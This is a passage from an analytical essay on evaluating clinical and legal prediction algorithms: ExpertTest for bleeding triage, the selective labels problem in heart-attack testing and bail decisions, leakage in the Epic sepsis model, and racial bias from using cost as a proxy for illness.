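The physicians were the least accurate because they were cautious. The cut-off of 7 gives the highest accuracy, but compared with the physicians, it sends home 109 more people who will have an adverse outcome and avoids 348 needless admissions. It is better only if missing one such patient is less harmful than about 3.2 needless admissions.

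The cut-off of 1 is a more serious rival to the physicians. To find out whether they knew anything that the score's nine facts did not contain, Alur and colleagues developed a method called ExpertTest:

1. Pair up patients whose nine facts are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the physicians' two decisions, so that each patient gets the decision made about the other.
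3. Count how many decisions now disagree with the outcomes.
4. Repeat the coin tosses 1,000 times and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If physicians use only the nine facts, or those facts plus guesswork, swapping the decisions within a pair should not change, on average, how well they fit the outcomes. If the real decisions nearly always fit better than the swapped ones, the physicians must be using something else.

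Among 1,000 pairs of identical patients, swapping the two decisions would have changed the number of errors in 44. In the rest, both patients got the same decision or had the same outcome. In 42 of the 44, the physicians had admitted the patient who did badly and sent home the one who did well. In the other 2, they did the reverse. A result this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 18 billion attempts. It doesn't depend on how heavily each kind of error is weighted, because each of these swaps adds or removes one missed patient and one needless admission together.

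A less accurate judge can have extra knowledge, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 patients have the same low score and 10 of them will bleed again, mostly because they take blood thinners, which are not part of the score. Sending everyone home based on the score is the right decision for 90% of them. A nervous physician asks about medicines and admits 40 patients, including 9 of the 10. The physician makes 32 errors (31 needless admissions and one miss) and is therefore only 68% accurate. Yet 9 of the 40 admitted patients bleed again, compared with 1 of the 60 who go home. A hospital could do better than either by keeping the score and adding a question about blood thinners.

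The method's weak point is its assumption that the decision to admit does not affect the outcome, which Alur and colleagues acknowledge is often false. A patient in a hospital bed is easier to treat urgently than one at home. If specialists treat some bleeding that would have stopped by itself, admitting patients helps produce the outcome that seems to justify it. Alur and colleagues reply that a separate specialist decides on the treatment, and that readmissions reveal many of the patients who should not have gone home. This reduces the problem but can't rule it out. Treatment could also bias the test against the physicians if prompt admission prevented deaths that would have shown they were right to admit.

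The result also applies only to those nine facts, and a system given the patient's whole record might already account for the blood thinners. In a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, summarised by epocrates, triage nurses predicted which patients would be admitted to hospital with 81.6% accuracy, and a machine-learning model did so with 85.4%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model did not improve it. Whether clinicians add information therefore has to be tested for each system and task. ExpertTest is hard to use on full records, though, because almost no two are the same.

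### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Triage software can also count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. The classification depends on what the developer intends the system for, so it is less clear how it applies to a general chatbot that people ask whether they should go to hospital.

Under the Act, developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine their data for biases, and test the system against measures and thresholds they set in advance. They must also state its accuracy in the instructions. The Act does not set a minimum sensitivity or specify whether a triage system should match the levels nurses assign or predict outcomes. A developer could therefore choose agreement with nurses as its measure, and a regulator would have to decide whether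 that was appropriate.

The system's design must let a person understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. TriageGO formally meets that requirement by leaving the final choice to the nurse, but a nurse with a full waiting room may have little time to disagree with the system.

The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, the high-risk duties do not yet apply to triage systems in December 2026, but the EU's existing medical device rules apply to those that count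 as devices.

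## Testing for heart attack: outcomes known only for the patients who were tested

The hospitals in the stomach-bleeding study had a rough idea of how every patient fared, because many of the people they wrongly sent home came back. Records of suspected heart attacks are much less complete. Doctors need an invasive test to be sure that a patient has a blocked coronary artery, and they test very few of the people who come to an emergency department, so nobody knows what the test would have found in the rest.

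The test is cardiac catheterisation. A cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries of the heart, releases dye and looks for a blockage on X-ray. The cardiologist can open a blockage during the same procedure with a stent, a small metal tube. Some patients have a stress test first, which monitors the heart while exercise or a drug makes it work harder. Catheterisation costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause kidney failure or a stroke, so hospitals can't test everyone.

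### What the missing results do to a score

An AI system reads the recorded facts about a patient, X. The doctor also notices things that nobody records, Z, such as a grey face. Write T = 1 if the doctor orders the test and Y = 1 if the patient has a blockage. From old records, researchers can estimate

P(Y = 1 | X, T = 1)

which is the chance of a blockage among tested patients with the same recorded facts. To find the patients whom doctors missed, they need P(Y = 1 | X, T = 0), the chance among untested patients. The two are equal only if, among patients with the same X, the doctor's choice is unrelated to who has a blockage. Any doctor who makes good use of Z breaks this condition. This is the selective labels problem: the missing outcomes belong to patients who differ from the others in ways that the record does not show.

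Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, so a model must give them all the same risk. Doctors notice that 200 of them look grey and sweaty, test those 200 and find blockages in 60. Of the other 800, 40 also have a blockage, but nobody knows this. If the model recommends testing all 1,000, its apparent value depends on what the analyst assumes about the 800 untested patients.

| Assumption about the 800 untested patients | Blockages among all 1,000 | Blockages the doctors missed |
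|---|---|---|
| They have blockages as often as the tested patients | 300 (30%) | 240 |
| None of them has a blockage | 60 (6%) | 0 |
| (True figures) | 100 (10%) | 40 |

Under the first assumption, the algorithm seems to find six times as many missed patients as it would. Under the second, all 800 of its extra tests look wasteful. Scoring the algorithm only on the 200 tested patients avoids both assumptions, but that score covers only people whom doctors already suspected of having a heart attack.

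### Wasted tests and missed patients

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022) covers 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterisation in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients then had a stent or bypass surgery. Mullainathan and Obermeyer treated these procedures as a sign that the test had found a blockage, but they are only a proxy, since cardiologists may sometimes insert a stent that the patient doesn't need.

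They trained a statistical model, much simpler than a modern language model, to predict whether a test would lead to treatment. The model used 16,405 facts available at the start of the visit, including the main symptom and two years of diagnoses and laboratory results. They checked its predictions on patients who were not in the training data.

Among the tested patients, only 1% of the tenth with the lowest risk predicted by the model needed treatment, compared with 55% of the tenth with the highest. Tests on the lowest-risk fifth cost about $1.35 million for each year of life gained, while the average for all tests was $89,714. About 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained, a common limit for judging value for money.

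The selective labels problem hardly affects this result. All of these patients had the test, so the record shows what doctors would have missed by not testing them. But the cost figures depend on the assumption that a stent reduces the harm from a blockage by a quarter.

Recommending new tests is much harder to justify from the record. Doctors tested only 38% of patients in the highest-risk group, but this alone doesn't show whether the doctors or the model was wrong. If the model's predictions were also right for untested patients, testing the high-risk ones would have found 2,738 more blockages, ten times the 266 that doctors found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider that number implausible.

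Doctors often look at an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which was among the information the main model lacked. Adding it lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of the patients with an ECG on file, and for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. Doctors therefore had good reasons to leave at least some of these untested patients untested.

### What happened to the patients nobody tested

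Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted how many untested patients died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or received a late diagnosis of heart damage in the next 30 days. They used these events instead of trying to guess the missing test results. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%.

The average event rate among untested patients was 1.1%, so testing everyone would make no sense. But the rate was 15.6% in the model's highest-risk group and 6.8% in the next. These two groups made up 0.9% of untested patients, or about 540 visits in the data held back from training, with roughly 45 events between them. With so few events, the exact percentages are uncertain, but a rate of 2% would have produced only about 11.

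The patients the model flagged were in real danger, but doctors could still have been right not to test them if they recognised a likely heart attack and judged the patient too frail for a stent. To check this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer excluded everyone who had received an ECG, since doctors give this cheap, painless test even to frail patients if they suspect heart trouble at all. Among the highest-risk patients who remained, 4.3% had an event. When they instead excluded everyone who had received a blood test for heart damage, the figure was 6.6%. The untested patients the model flagged were also 58.5 years old on average, ten years younger than those with a recorded reason to avoid treatment.

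Later events are an imperfect substitute for the test. Some of the deaths probably had nothing to do with a blockage, so counting them would overstate the number of missed patients. But the hospital had no record of survivors who went elsewhere for treatment, so some missed patients may not have been counted.

### Shifts that test more

Some triage teams send more patients for testing than others, and a patient who arrives at seven in the evening may meet a different team from one who arrives at eight. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used these differences as a natural experiment. For each patient, they calculated how often doctors tested the other patients on the same shift, then compared patients who arrived on high-testing and low-testing shifts. They adjusted for predicted risk and for the hour, day and time of year.

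More testing had no measurable effect on patients' health overall. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, the one-year death rate was 2.6 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest-testing ones, a difference of about a third.

The size of this effect is hard to believe. By one estimate in the study, 32.3% of the highest-risk patients were tested in the quarter of shifts with the most testing, and 5.8% in the quarter with the least. A difference of 26.5 points in testing and 2.6 points in deaths would mean that about every ten extra tests prevented one death, which is a lot for a treatment that removes a quarter of the harm. The study's Monday evening example gives a much smaller difference in testing, 19.9% against 16.8%. On those figures, more than four in five extra tests would have had to prevent a death. Either chance has exaggerated the effect,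 or staff on the high-testing shifts also did something else that helped. The conclusion that some high-risk patients needed a test is more credible than the number of lives saved.

The study's estimate of how many patients needed a test but did not get one also has a very wide range, from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number whom doctors tested. The study does show why telling doctors to test less would be a poor remedy. On low-testing shifts, doctors tested fewer low-risk patients (0.4% instead of 3.0%), but they also tested fewer of the highest-risk patients, by a similar proportion.

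### How selection can turn a signal upside down

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (November 2026), Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer reported a less encouraging result for AI models that read ECGs. They trained three models on patients who had undergone catheterisation, to predict who would need a stent or bypass. Among catheterised patients, the models' AUC (how often they rank a patient with the outcome above one without it) was 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, with serious cardiac events in the next 30 days as the outcome, it was 0.38 to 0.48. Random ranking would score 0.5, so the models tended to rank untested patients who went on to have a cardiac event below those who did not.

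Schubert and colleagues explain this by noting that some heart attacks show on an ECG and others don't. Doctors rarely send someone with a normal ECG for catheterisation unless something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood test, so the few who are tested are often seriously ill. The following invented example shows how this can mislead a model. The normal-ECG and abnormal-ECG groups each include 100 patients whose disease doesn't show on the ECG. In each group, doctors test 90 of these patients because of their symptoms. They also test a tenth of the other patients with a normal ECG and half of the others with an abnormal one.

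| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With disease | 120 (12%) | 300 (30%) |
| Tested patients | 180 | 540 |
| With disease | 92 (51%) | 190 (35%) |
| Untested patients | 820 | 460 |
| With disease | 28 (3%) | 110 (24%) |

A model trained on the tested patients will learn that a normal ECG signals higher risk than an abnormal one. The opposite is true for the untested patients, whom the hospital wants the model to help. More data from tested patients would not fix this, because the model has learned the correct pattern for that group. In simulations, Schubert and colleagues found the same failure even when the risk estimates for tested patients were perfect.

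Their remedy is to train the model only on disease that an ECG can reveal. Using data on Chinese patients who had all had the invasive test, they trained separate models for different kinds of heart attack and tried them on the untested Americans. Models trained on the kinds that show clearly on an ECG had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.71. A model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves no trace on the ECG, had an AUC of 0.31. These figures are approximate because 30-day events are again a stand-in for missed heart attacks.

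This doesn't overturn the earlier study's finding that events among untested patients rose with predicted risk. That model had far more information than an ECG, and its training made some use of untested patients' outcomes. But the new result shows that a good score among tested patients is very weak evidence about untested patients, and can even point in the wrong direction.

### Contraction

Bail decisions create the same gap. Judges release some defendants before trial and jail others, and nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime or missed the court date if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way round this, called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others.

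Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 180 go on to commit a crime or miss court. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 126 do so. The researcher then takes these steps:

1. Start with the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, since the outcome is known for all of them.
2. Have the algorithm rank them by risk.
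3. Remove the riskiest 200, as if the algorithm had jailed them. This leaves 700, the same number as the strict judge released.
4. Count the failures among those 700 and compare them with the strict judge's.

| | Jailed | Released | Failures among those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 100 | 900 | 180 |
| Strict judge | 300 | 700 | 126 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm | 300 | 700 | 84 |

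At the same jailing rate, the algorithm's choices lead to a third fewer failures. The researcher never has to guess an outcome, because the algorithm only removes people from a group that a judge released. The study of heart tests could identify wasted tests for the same reason.

Contraction tests the lenient judge and the algorithm together, because the judge jailed 100 people before the algorithm was given the list. The judge may have noticed something in court that was not in the file, and the algorithm alone might have released some of those people. Contraction also can't evaluate any policy that releases more people than the lenient judge did, and its result will be very noisy if that judge heard only a few cases.

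*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences between judges to study bail in New York. In one simulation, releasing people according to an algorithm's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could be reduced at the same time. This partly answers the objection that judges care about more than the single outcome the algorithm predicts.

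Both figures are upper estimates from a simulation, and no court had tried the policy. Cutting jailing by 41.9% may also mean releasing people whom even lenient judges would have jailed. The estimate has to rely on an assumption for those people because their outcomes can't be observed. It takes fewer assumptions to show that the algorithm can do better than stricter judges at choosing whom else to jail.

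### When decision-makers are not comparable

Contraction and the comparison of shifts, which economists call leniency designs, both depend on conditions that the data can only partly confirm. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) lists the usual ones: cases are assigned at random, decision-makers affect outcomes only through their decisions, and decision-makers can be consistently ordered from lenient to strict, so that a strict judge jails everyone a lenient judge would jail, and some others.

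| Condition | How it could fail for judges | How it could fail for hospital shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Near-random assignment | The lenient judge sits on days with minor charges | Sicker patients arrive at night, when teams test less |
| Consistent ordering | The lenient judge is harsh on drug offences | One team tests chest pain more, another breathlessness |
| Effect only through the decision | The lenient judge also orders closer supervision | The team that tests more also gives medicines sooner |

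If cases are not assigned at random, the algorithm can seem better than it is because its cases were easier. Suppose the lenient judge in the example had lower-risk defendants, and only 100 of the 900 failed. Removing 200 of the 900 at random would leave about 78 failures, so an algorithm with no skill would seem far better than the strict judge, who had 126.

If decision-makers don't rank people consistently, two who differ in strictness may be choosing among different kinds of people. Matching their overall rates then doesn't make the comparison fair, and a difference in outcomes no longer measures the effect of being slightly stricter.

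The condition that decision-makers affect outcomes only through their decisions can fail in bail cases because judges have more than two options. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge chooses whether to set bail and how much, and the defendant may or may not pay. Two judges with the same release rate may therefore release people on very different terms.

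Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, race and income, and differed only slightly in predicted risk. They also argue that a team which gave better care in general would have helped all patients, whereas only high-risk patients benefited from high-testing shifts. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because quicker or more attentive care would probably help the sickest patients most.

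Measures of leniency can be biased when there are many decision-makers with few cases each. If a judge hears only ten cases, each one makes up a tenth of the judge's measured leniency, so the measure partly reflects the case under study. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a practical manual, recommends an estimator that removes this bias. The heart study dealt with it by leaving each patient out when calculating their shift's testing rate.

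### Cases that every expert refuses

All these methods need experts who disagree. Inconsistency made the psychologists in Goldberg's study less accurate, but it also makes a record more useful, because similar people receive different decisions and researchers can compare the results. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) uses a model of hiring to argue that an algorithm can remove the human bias in its training data only if the human decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise it will preserve the bias or make it worse.

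If every expert refuses a certain kind of case, there are no outcomes for those cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests treating cases that experts consistently refuse as if the outcome had been bad. This is sensible when the experts agree because they have good reason to expect a bad outcome. But the selectors at St George's also agreed with one another, and the method would have recorded the applicants they consistently turned away as bad doctors.

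The problem is particularly difficult for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Doctors often withdraw life support when they expect no recovery, and the patient then dies, so nobody learns whether the prediction was right. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) found that models that perform equally well on patients with known outcomes can make different predictions for those whose outcomes are unknown. The choice of model matters most for this second group, but a hospital can't make it by comparing performance on known outcomes.

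*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes evaluating patients whose outcomes were observed separately from those whose outcomes were not. The standard for the first group is whether the patient recovered. For the second, experts estimate whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. This is better than ignoring the second group, but it brings back expert opinion as the standard, along with any undue pessimism the experts share.

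### Bounds on what nobody observed

A researcher can calculate the lowest and highest possible rates of blockage without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. In the example of 1,000 patients with identical records, doctors found blockages in 60 of the 200 people they tested and left 800 untested, so the total is between 60 and 860, or 6% to 86%. If doctors choose patients at least as well as chance, the untested have blockages no more often than the tested, and the upper bound falls to 30%. The true figure of 10% is inside both ranges, but a hospital couldn't use either one to decide whether to test more people.

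Bounds are more useful when few outcomes are missing. Suppose doctors had tested 900 of the 1,000 and found 180 blockages. The total would be between 180 and 280. An algorithm that predicted "no blockage" for everyone would be right about at least 720 people, so it would certainly be more accurate than one that predicted "blockage" for everyone.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) develops a much more general version of this idea that also covers fairness between two groups. The method requires no assumption about how experts chose the cases. It can sometimes show that an existing algorithm is inferior whatever the missing outcomes are, and it then constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. The October 2026 draft does not apply the method to real data, so it is unclear how often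 real records would allow such a conclusion.

Liu and colleagues also point out that the accuracy figures the EU's AI Act requires from developers may be misleading if they come only from observed outcomes. Fairness comparisons based only on observed outcomes can also mislead. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) criticises comparing groups only among accepted people, and uses a second model to predict the missing outcomes. The comparison is then only as good as those predictions, and a model trained on accepted people can easily repeat the error in the first row of the table of 1,000 patients.

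Other recent work combines such tools into complete evaluations. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed and tried on real criminal justice decisions. The methods give some existing rules of thumb a firmer basis and estimate performance more precisely. They also let researchers test whether people decide better with an AI recommendation than without one, which is closer to how hospitals and courts would use the system.

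### Testing some patients at random

The natural experiments disappear if one algorithm replaces all the human decision-makers, because it makes the same decision about every similar case. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model accepts only one of two kinds of people. Everyone it accepts turns out well, so retraining on their outcomes makes the model more committed to the same rule. It receives no information about the people it refuses. (La Caixa's plan to train its filter on rejected proposals carries a similar risk.)

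The direct solution is to accept, at random, a few cases that the system or the experts would have refused. Suppose the hospital in the first example tests 80 of its 800 untested patients, chosen at random, and finds 4 blockages. Allowing for chance, about 11 to 98 of the 800 have one. The range for the share of all 1,000 patients with a blockage narrows from 6–86% to about 7–16%, without any assumption about how doctors chose the original 200.

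But 76 of those 80 people would have undergone a test that did them no good and could have caused a stroke. A doctor should do what is best for each patient, and ordering a seemingly unnecessary test to improve a database violates that duty. This objection is weaker where acceptance is harmless, as when a funder sends a rejected proposal to peer review. It is stronger in bail cases, where a randomly released defendant may injure someone who never agreed to take part. An unapproved drug can be just as dangerous, which is why people normally receive one only in a controlled trial.

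The best reply to objections to random testing is that the doctor's judgement is sometimes itself in doubt. Among the high-risk untested patients in the heart study, the rate of serious events was about four times the guideline threshold, so leaving them untested was also risky. A trial that randomly offered half of such patients a test, with their consent, could be in their interest. Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe random testing of some high-risk patients as the ideal experiment, though they did not run one. The reply doesn't work for low-risk patients, who would have little to gain from a test. For them, researchers may have to accept wide bounds or rely on later events.

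A hospital could randomise the warning instead of the test. The system would flag a random half of high-risk patients to their doctors, who would decide as usual whether to test. Comparing deaths and heart damage in the two halves would show whether the warnings helped, and nobody would have a test that their doctor considered unwise. However, the experiment would reveal nothing about patients whose doctors ignored the warning.

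## Sepsis alerts and care programmes: when the recorded outcome is the wrong one

The heart-attack records had no test result for most patients. Even when a hospital has recorded an outcome for every patient, it can still test an AI system badly if that outcome is a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Two American algorithms, one that warned of sepsis and one that chose patients for extra care, passed their makers' tests against proxy outcomes.

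### What the Epic sepsis model learned to predict

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection that damages the patient's organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so hospitals want a warning before the condition is obvious. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which released a sepsis model in 2018. The first version is a weighted formula, far simpler than a language model. It converts a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

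Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic calculated those figures by counting a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Both choices made the recorded outcome depend on the hospital's response. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed would probably not have been billed for it, and would have been counted as not having sepsis.

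Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They defined sepsis mainly by clinical criteria, such as signs of inflammation together with a failing organ. The model's AUC was 0.63. The table shows the results at the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6.

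| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of hospital stays and caught 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity). Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught 18%. Only 12% of the alerts were right. Doctors had treated most of the 843 detected patients promptly, but 183 had not received antibiotics in time. The hospital would therefore have had about 38 alerts for every patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

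Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, thought the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. He did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but he thought its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

### What a blood culture order gives away

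Even the figure of 0.63 was too generous, because it included predictions that the model made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. This is a form of leakage, although here the answer comes from the patient's own record and not from anything the model read in training. It happens in a few steps:

1. A doctor thinks a feverish patient may have sepsis and orders a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood.
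2. The order enters the patient's record, often along with antibiotics and other tests.
3. The model reads the record, and the patient's score rises.
4. An hour later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis.
5. An analyst compares the times in steps 3 and 4 and credits the model with an early warning.

An invented example shows how much this can inflate a result. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and doctors order cultures for 100 patients, including 40 of the 50. A rule that flags every patient with a culture order has a sensitivity of 80% (40 of 50) and a specificity of 94% (890 of 950). The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of the two, here 0.87, which looks excellent. But the rule flags patients only after their doctors have ordered cultures. Before the orders, it gives all 1,000 patients the same result, so its AUC is 0.5.

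In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They scored the Epic model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

| Predictions that count | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
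| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors ordered a culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. About 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, the same as among all patients. This could not show up in the second row because in 85% of sepsis cases doctors had acted before the patient met the criteria. Of the four kinds of order, blood cultures had the largest effect. Discarding only the predictions made after a culture order reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, while doing the same for fluids reduced it to 0.61.

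The drop could also have arisen because the model has less data early in a stay. The median number of orders on file was 22 when doctors first acted and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. More than half of the Epic model's loss could therefore be due to the greater difficulty of predicting earlier. The hospital should reach the same conclusion either way, because the warnings it was paying for, those that came before doctors suspected sepsis, were worthless.

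The formal criteria may also set the start of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition that many models learn to predict. Even a model that perfectly predicted Sepsis-3 three hours ahead would alert four hours after these clinicians would have started treatment. Clinicians may suspect sepsis more readily in a survey than on a busy ward, but seven hours is a large gap.

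### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The new version therefore passes the test that the old one failed at Michigan. False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to reach that sensitivity varied from 14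 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that used another's threshold could get very different results.

Measured performance also depends on what counts as one prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the untuned second version as a silent trial in three hospitals around Boston. Following common practice, they first took one score per patient: the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay for patients without sepsis. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. But nobody on the ward knows in advance which eight hours matter. When they checked each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The tuned models in the four-system study scored 0.75 to 0.85 on a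 similar measure over 12 hours, so tuning may help a great deal.

Both studies still have the original problem with the outcome, because they counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If the model flags a patient whom every doctor overlooks, and the patient dies of untreated sepsis, the flag counts as a false alarm. Live alerts can distort the outcome in the other direction, because an alert may prompt the orders that make a patient count as a case. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched versions, which is somewhat reassuring, but their study was not designed to show whether fewer patients died.

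### Cost in place of illness

The second algorithm, a widely used commercial product, chose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems rank patients by a risk score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked family doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

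The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict what their care would cost the following year. It was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who checked the scores against costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

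Yet at the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more active chronic illnesses than White patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia.

The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients could be sicker than white patients with the same costs. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, it spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients can find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence of distrust among Black patients and of doctors treating them differently. The unequal treatment affected the algorithm through cost data rather than through prejudiced decisions about whom to select,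 which the program at St George's had copied.

To test how much the choice of outcome mattered, the researchers trained new versions of the algorithm on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients when the algorithm was trained to predict total cost, and 26.7% when it was trained to predict active chronic conditions. The more widely quoted figures, 17.7% and 46.5%, come from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the original algorithm's threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill. The simulation used race directly, and none of the retrained versions produced such a large change.

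Doctors made the final choice of patients but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 they were working towards putting such changes into a future version, with the researchers unpaid. The 84% reduction was measured on past data, so it does not show how many more Black patients later got a place on a care programme.

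Total cost is a poor guide to who should get a place in a care programme, even for an insurer, because the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies and they increase spending on things like primary care. Predicting cost was still a defensible choice, since the programmes exist partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted it. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect guide, because some very sick patients may benefit little. A hospital would most like to know how much each patient would benefit from the programme, but measuring that would require comparing similar patients with and without a place.

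### Two definitions of a fair score

An auditor could try to catch such problems with a general definition of fairness, but a system can rarely satisfy two of the popular definitions at once. The first, calibration within groups, requires that people with the same score have the same rate of the outcome whichever group they belong to. The second, equal error rates, requires that the system have the same sensitivity and specificity for every group.

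The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a system that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, includes an account of the case by Loftus and colleagues. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial discrimination because its error rates differed between groups. The maker of COMPAS replied that the scores were calibrated. Both claims could be true, as an invented example shows. A system gives everyone a risk of either 60% or 10% and flags those at 60%.

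| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With the outcome | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Rated 60% | 800 | 200 |
| Of these, with the outcome | 480 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Rated 10% | 200 | 800 |
| Of these, with the outcome | 20 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| Sensitivity | 480 of 500 (96%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| False alarms among people without the outcome | 320 of 500 (64%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

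The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. But among people who would never have the outcome, those in group A are more than six times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

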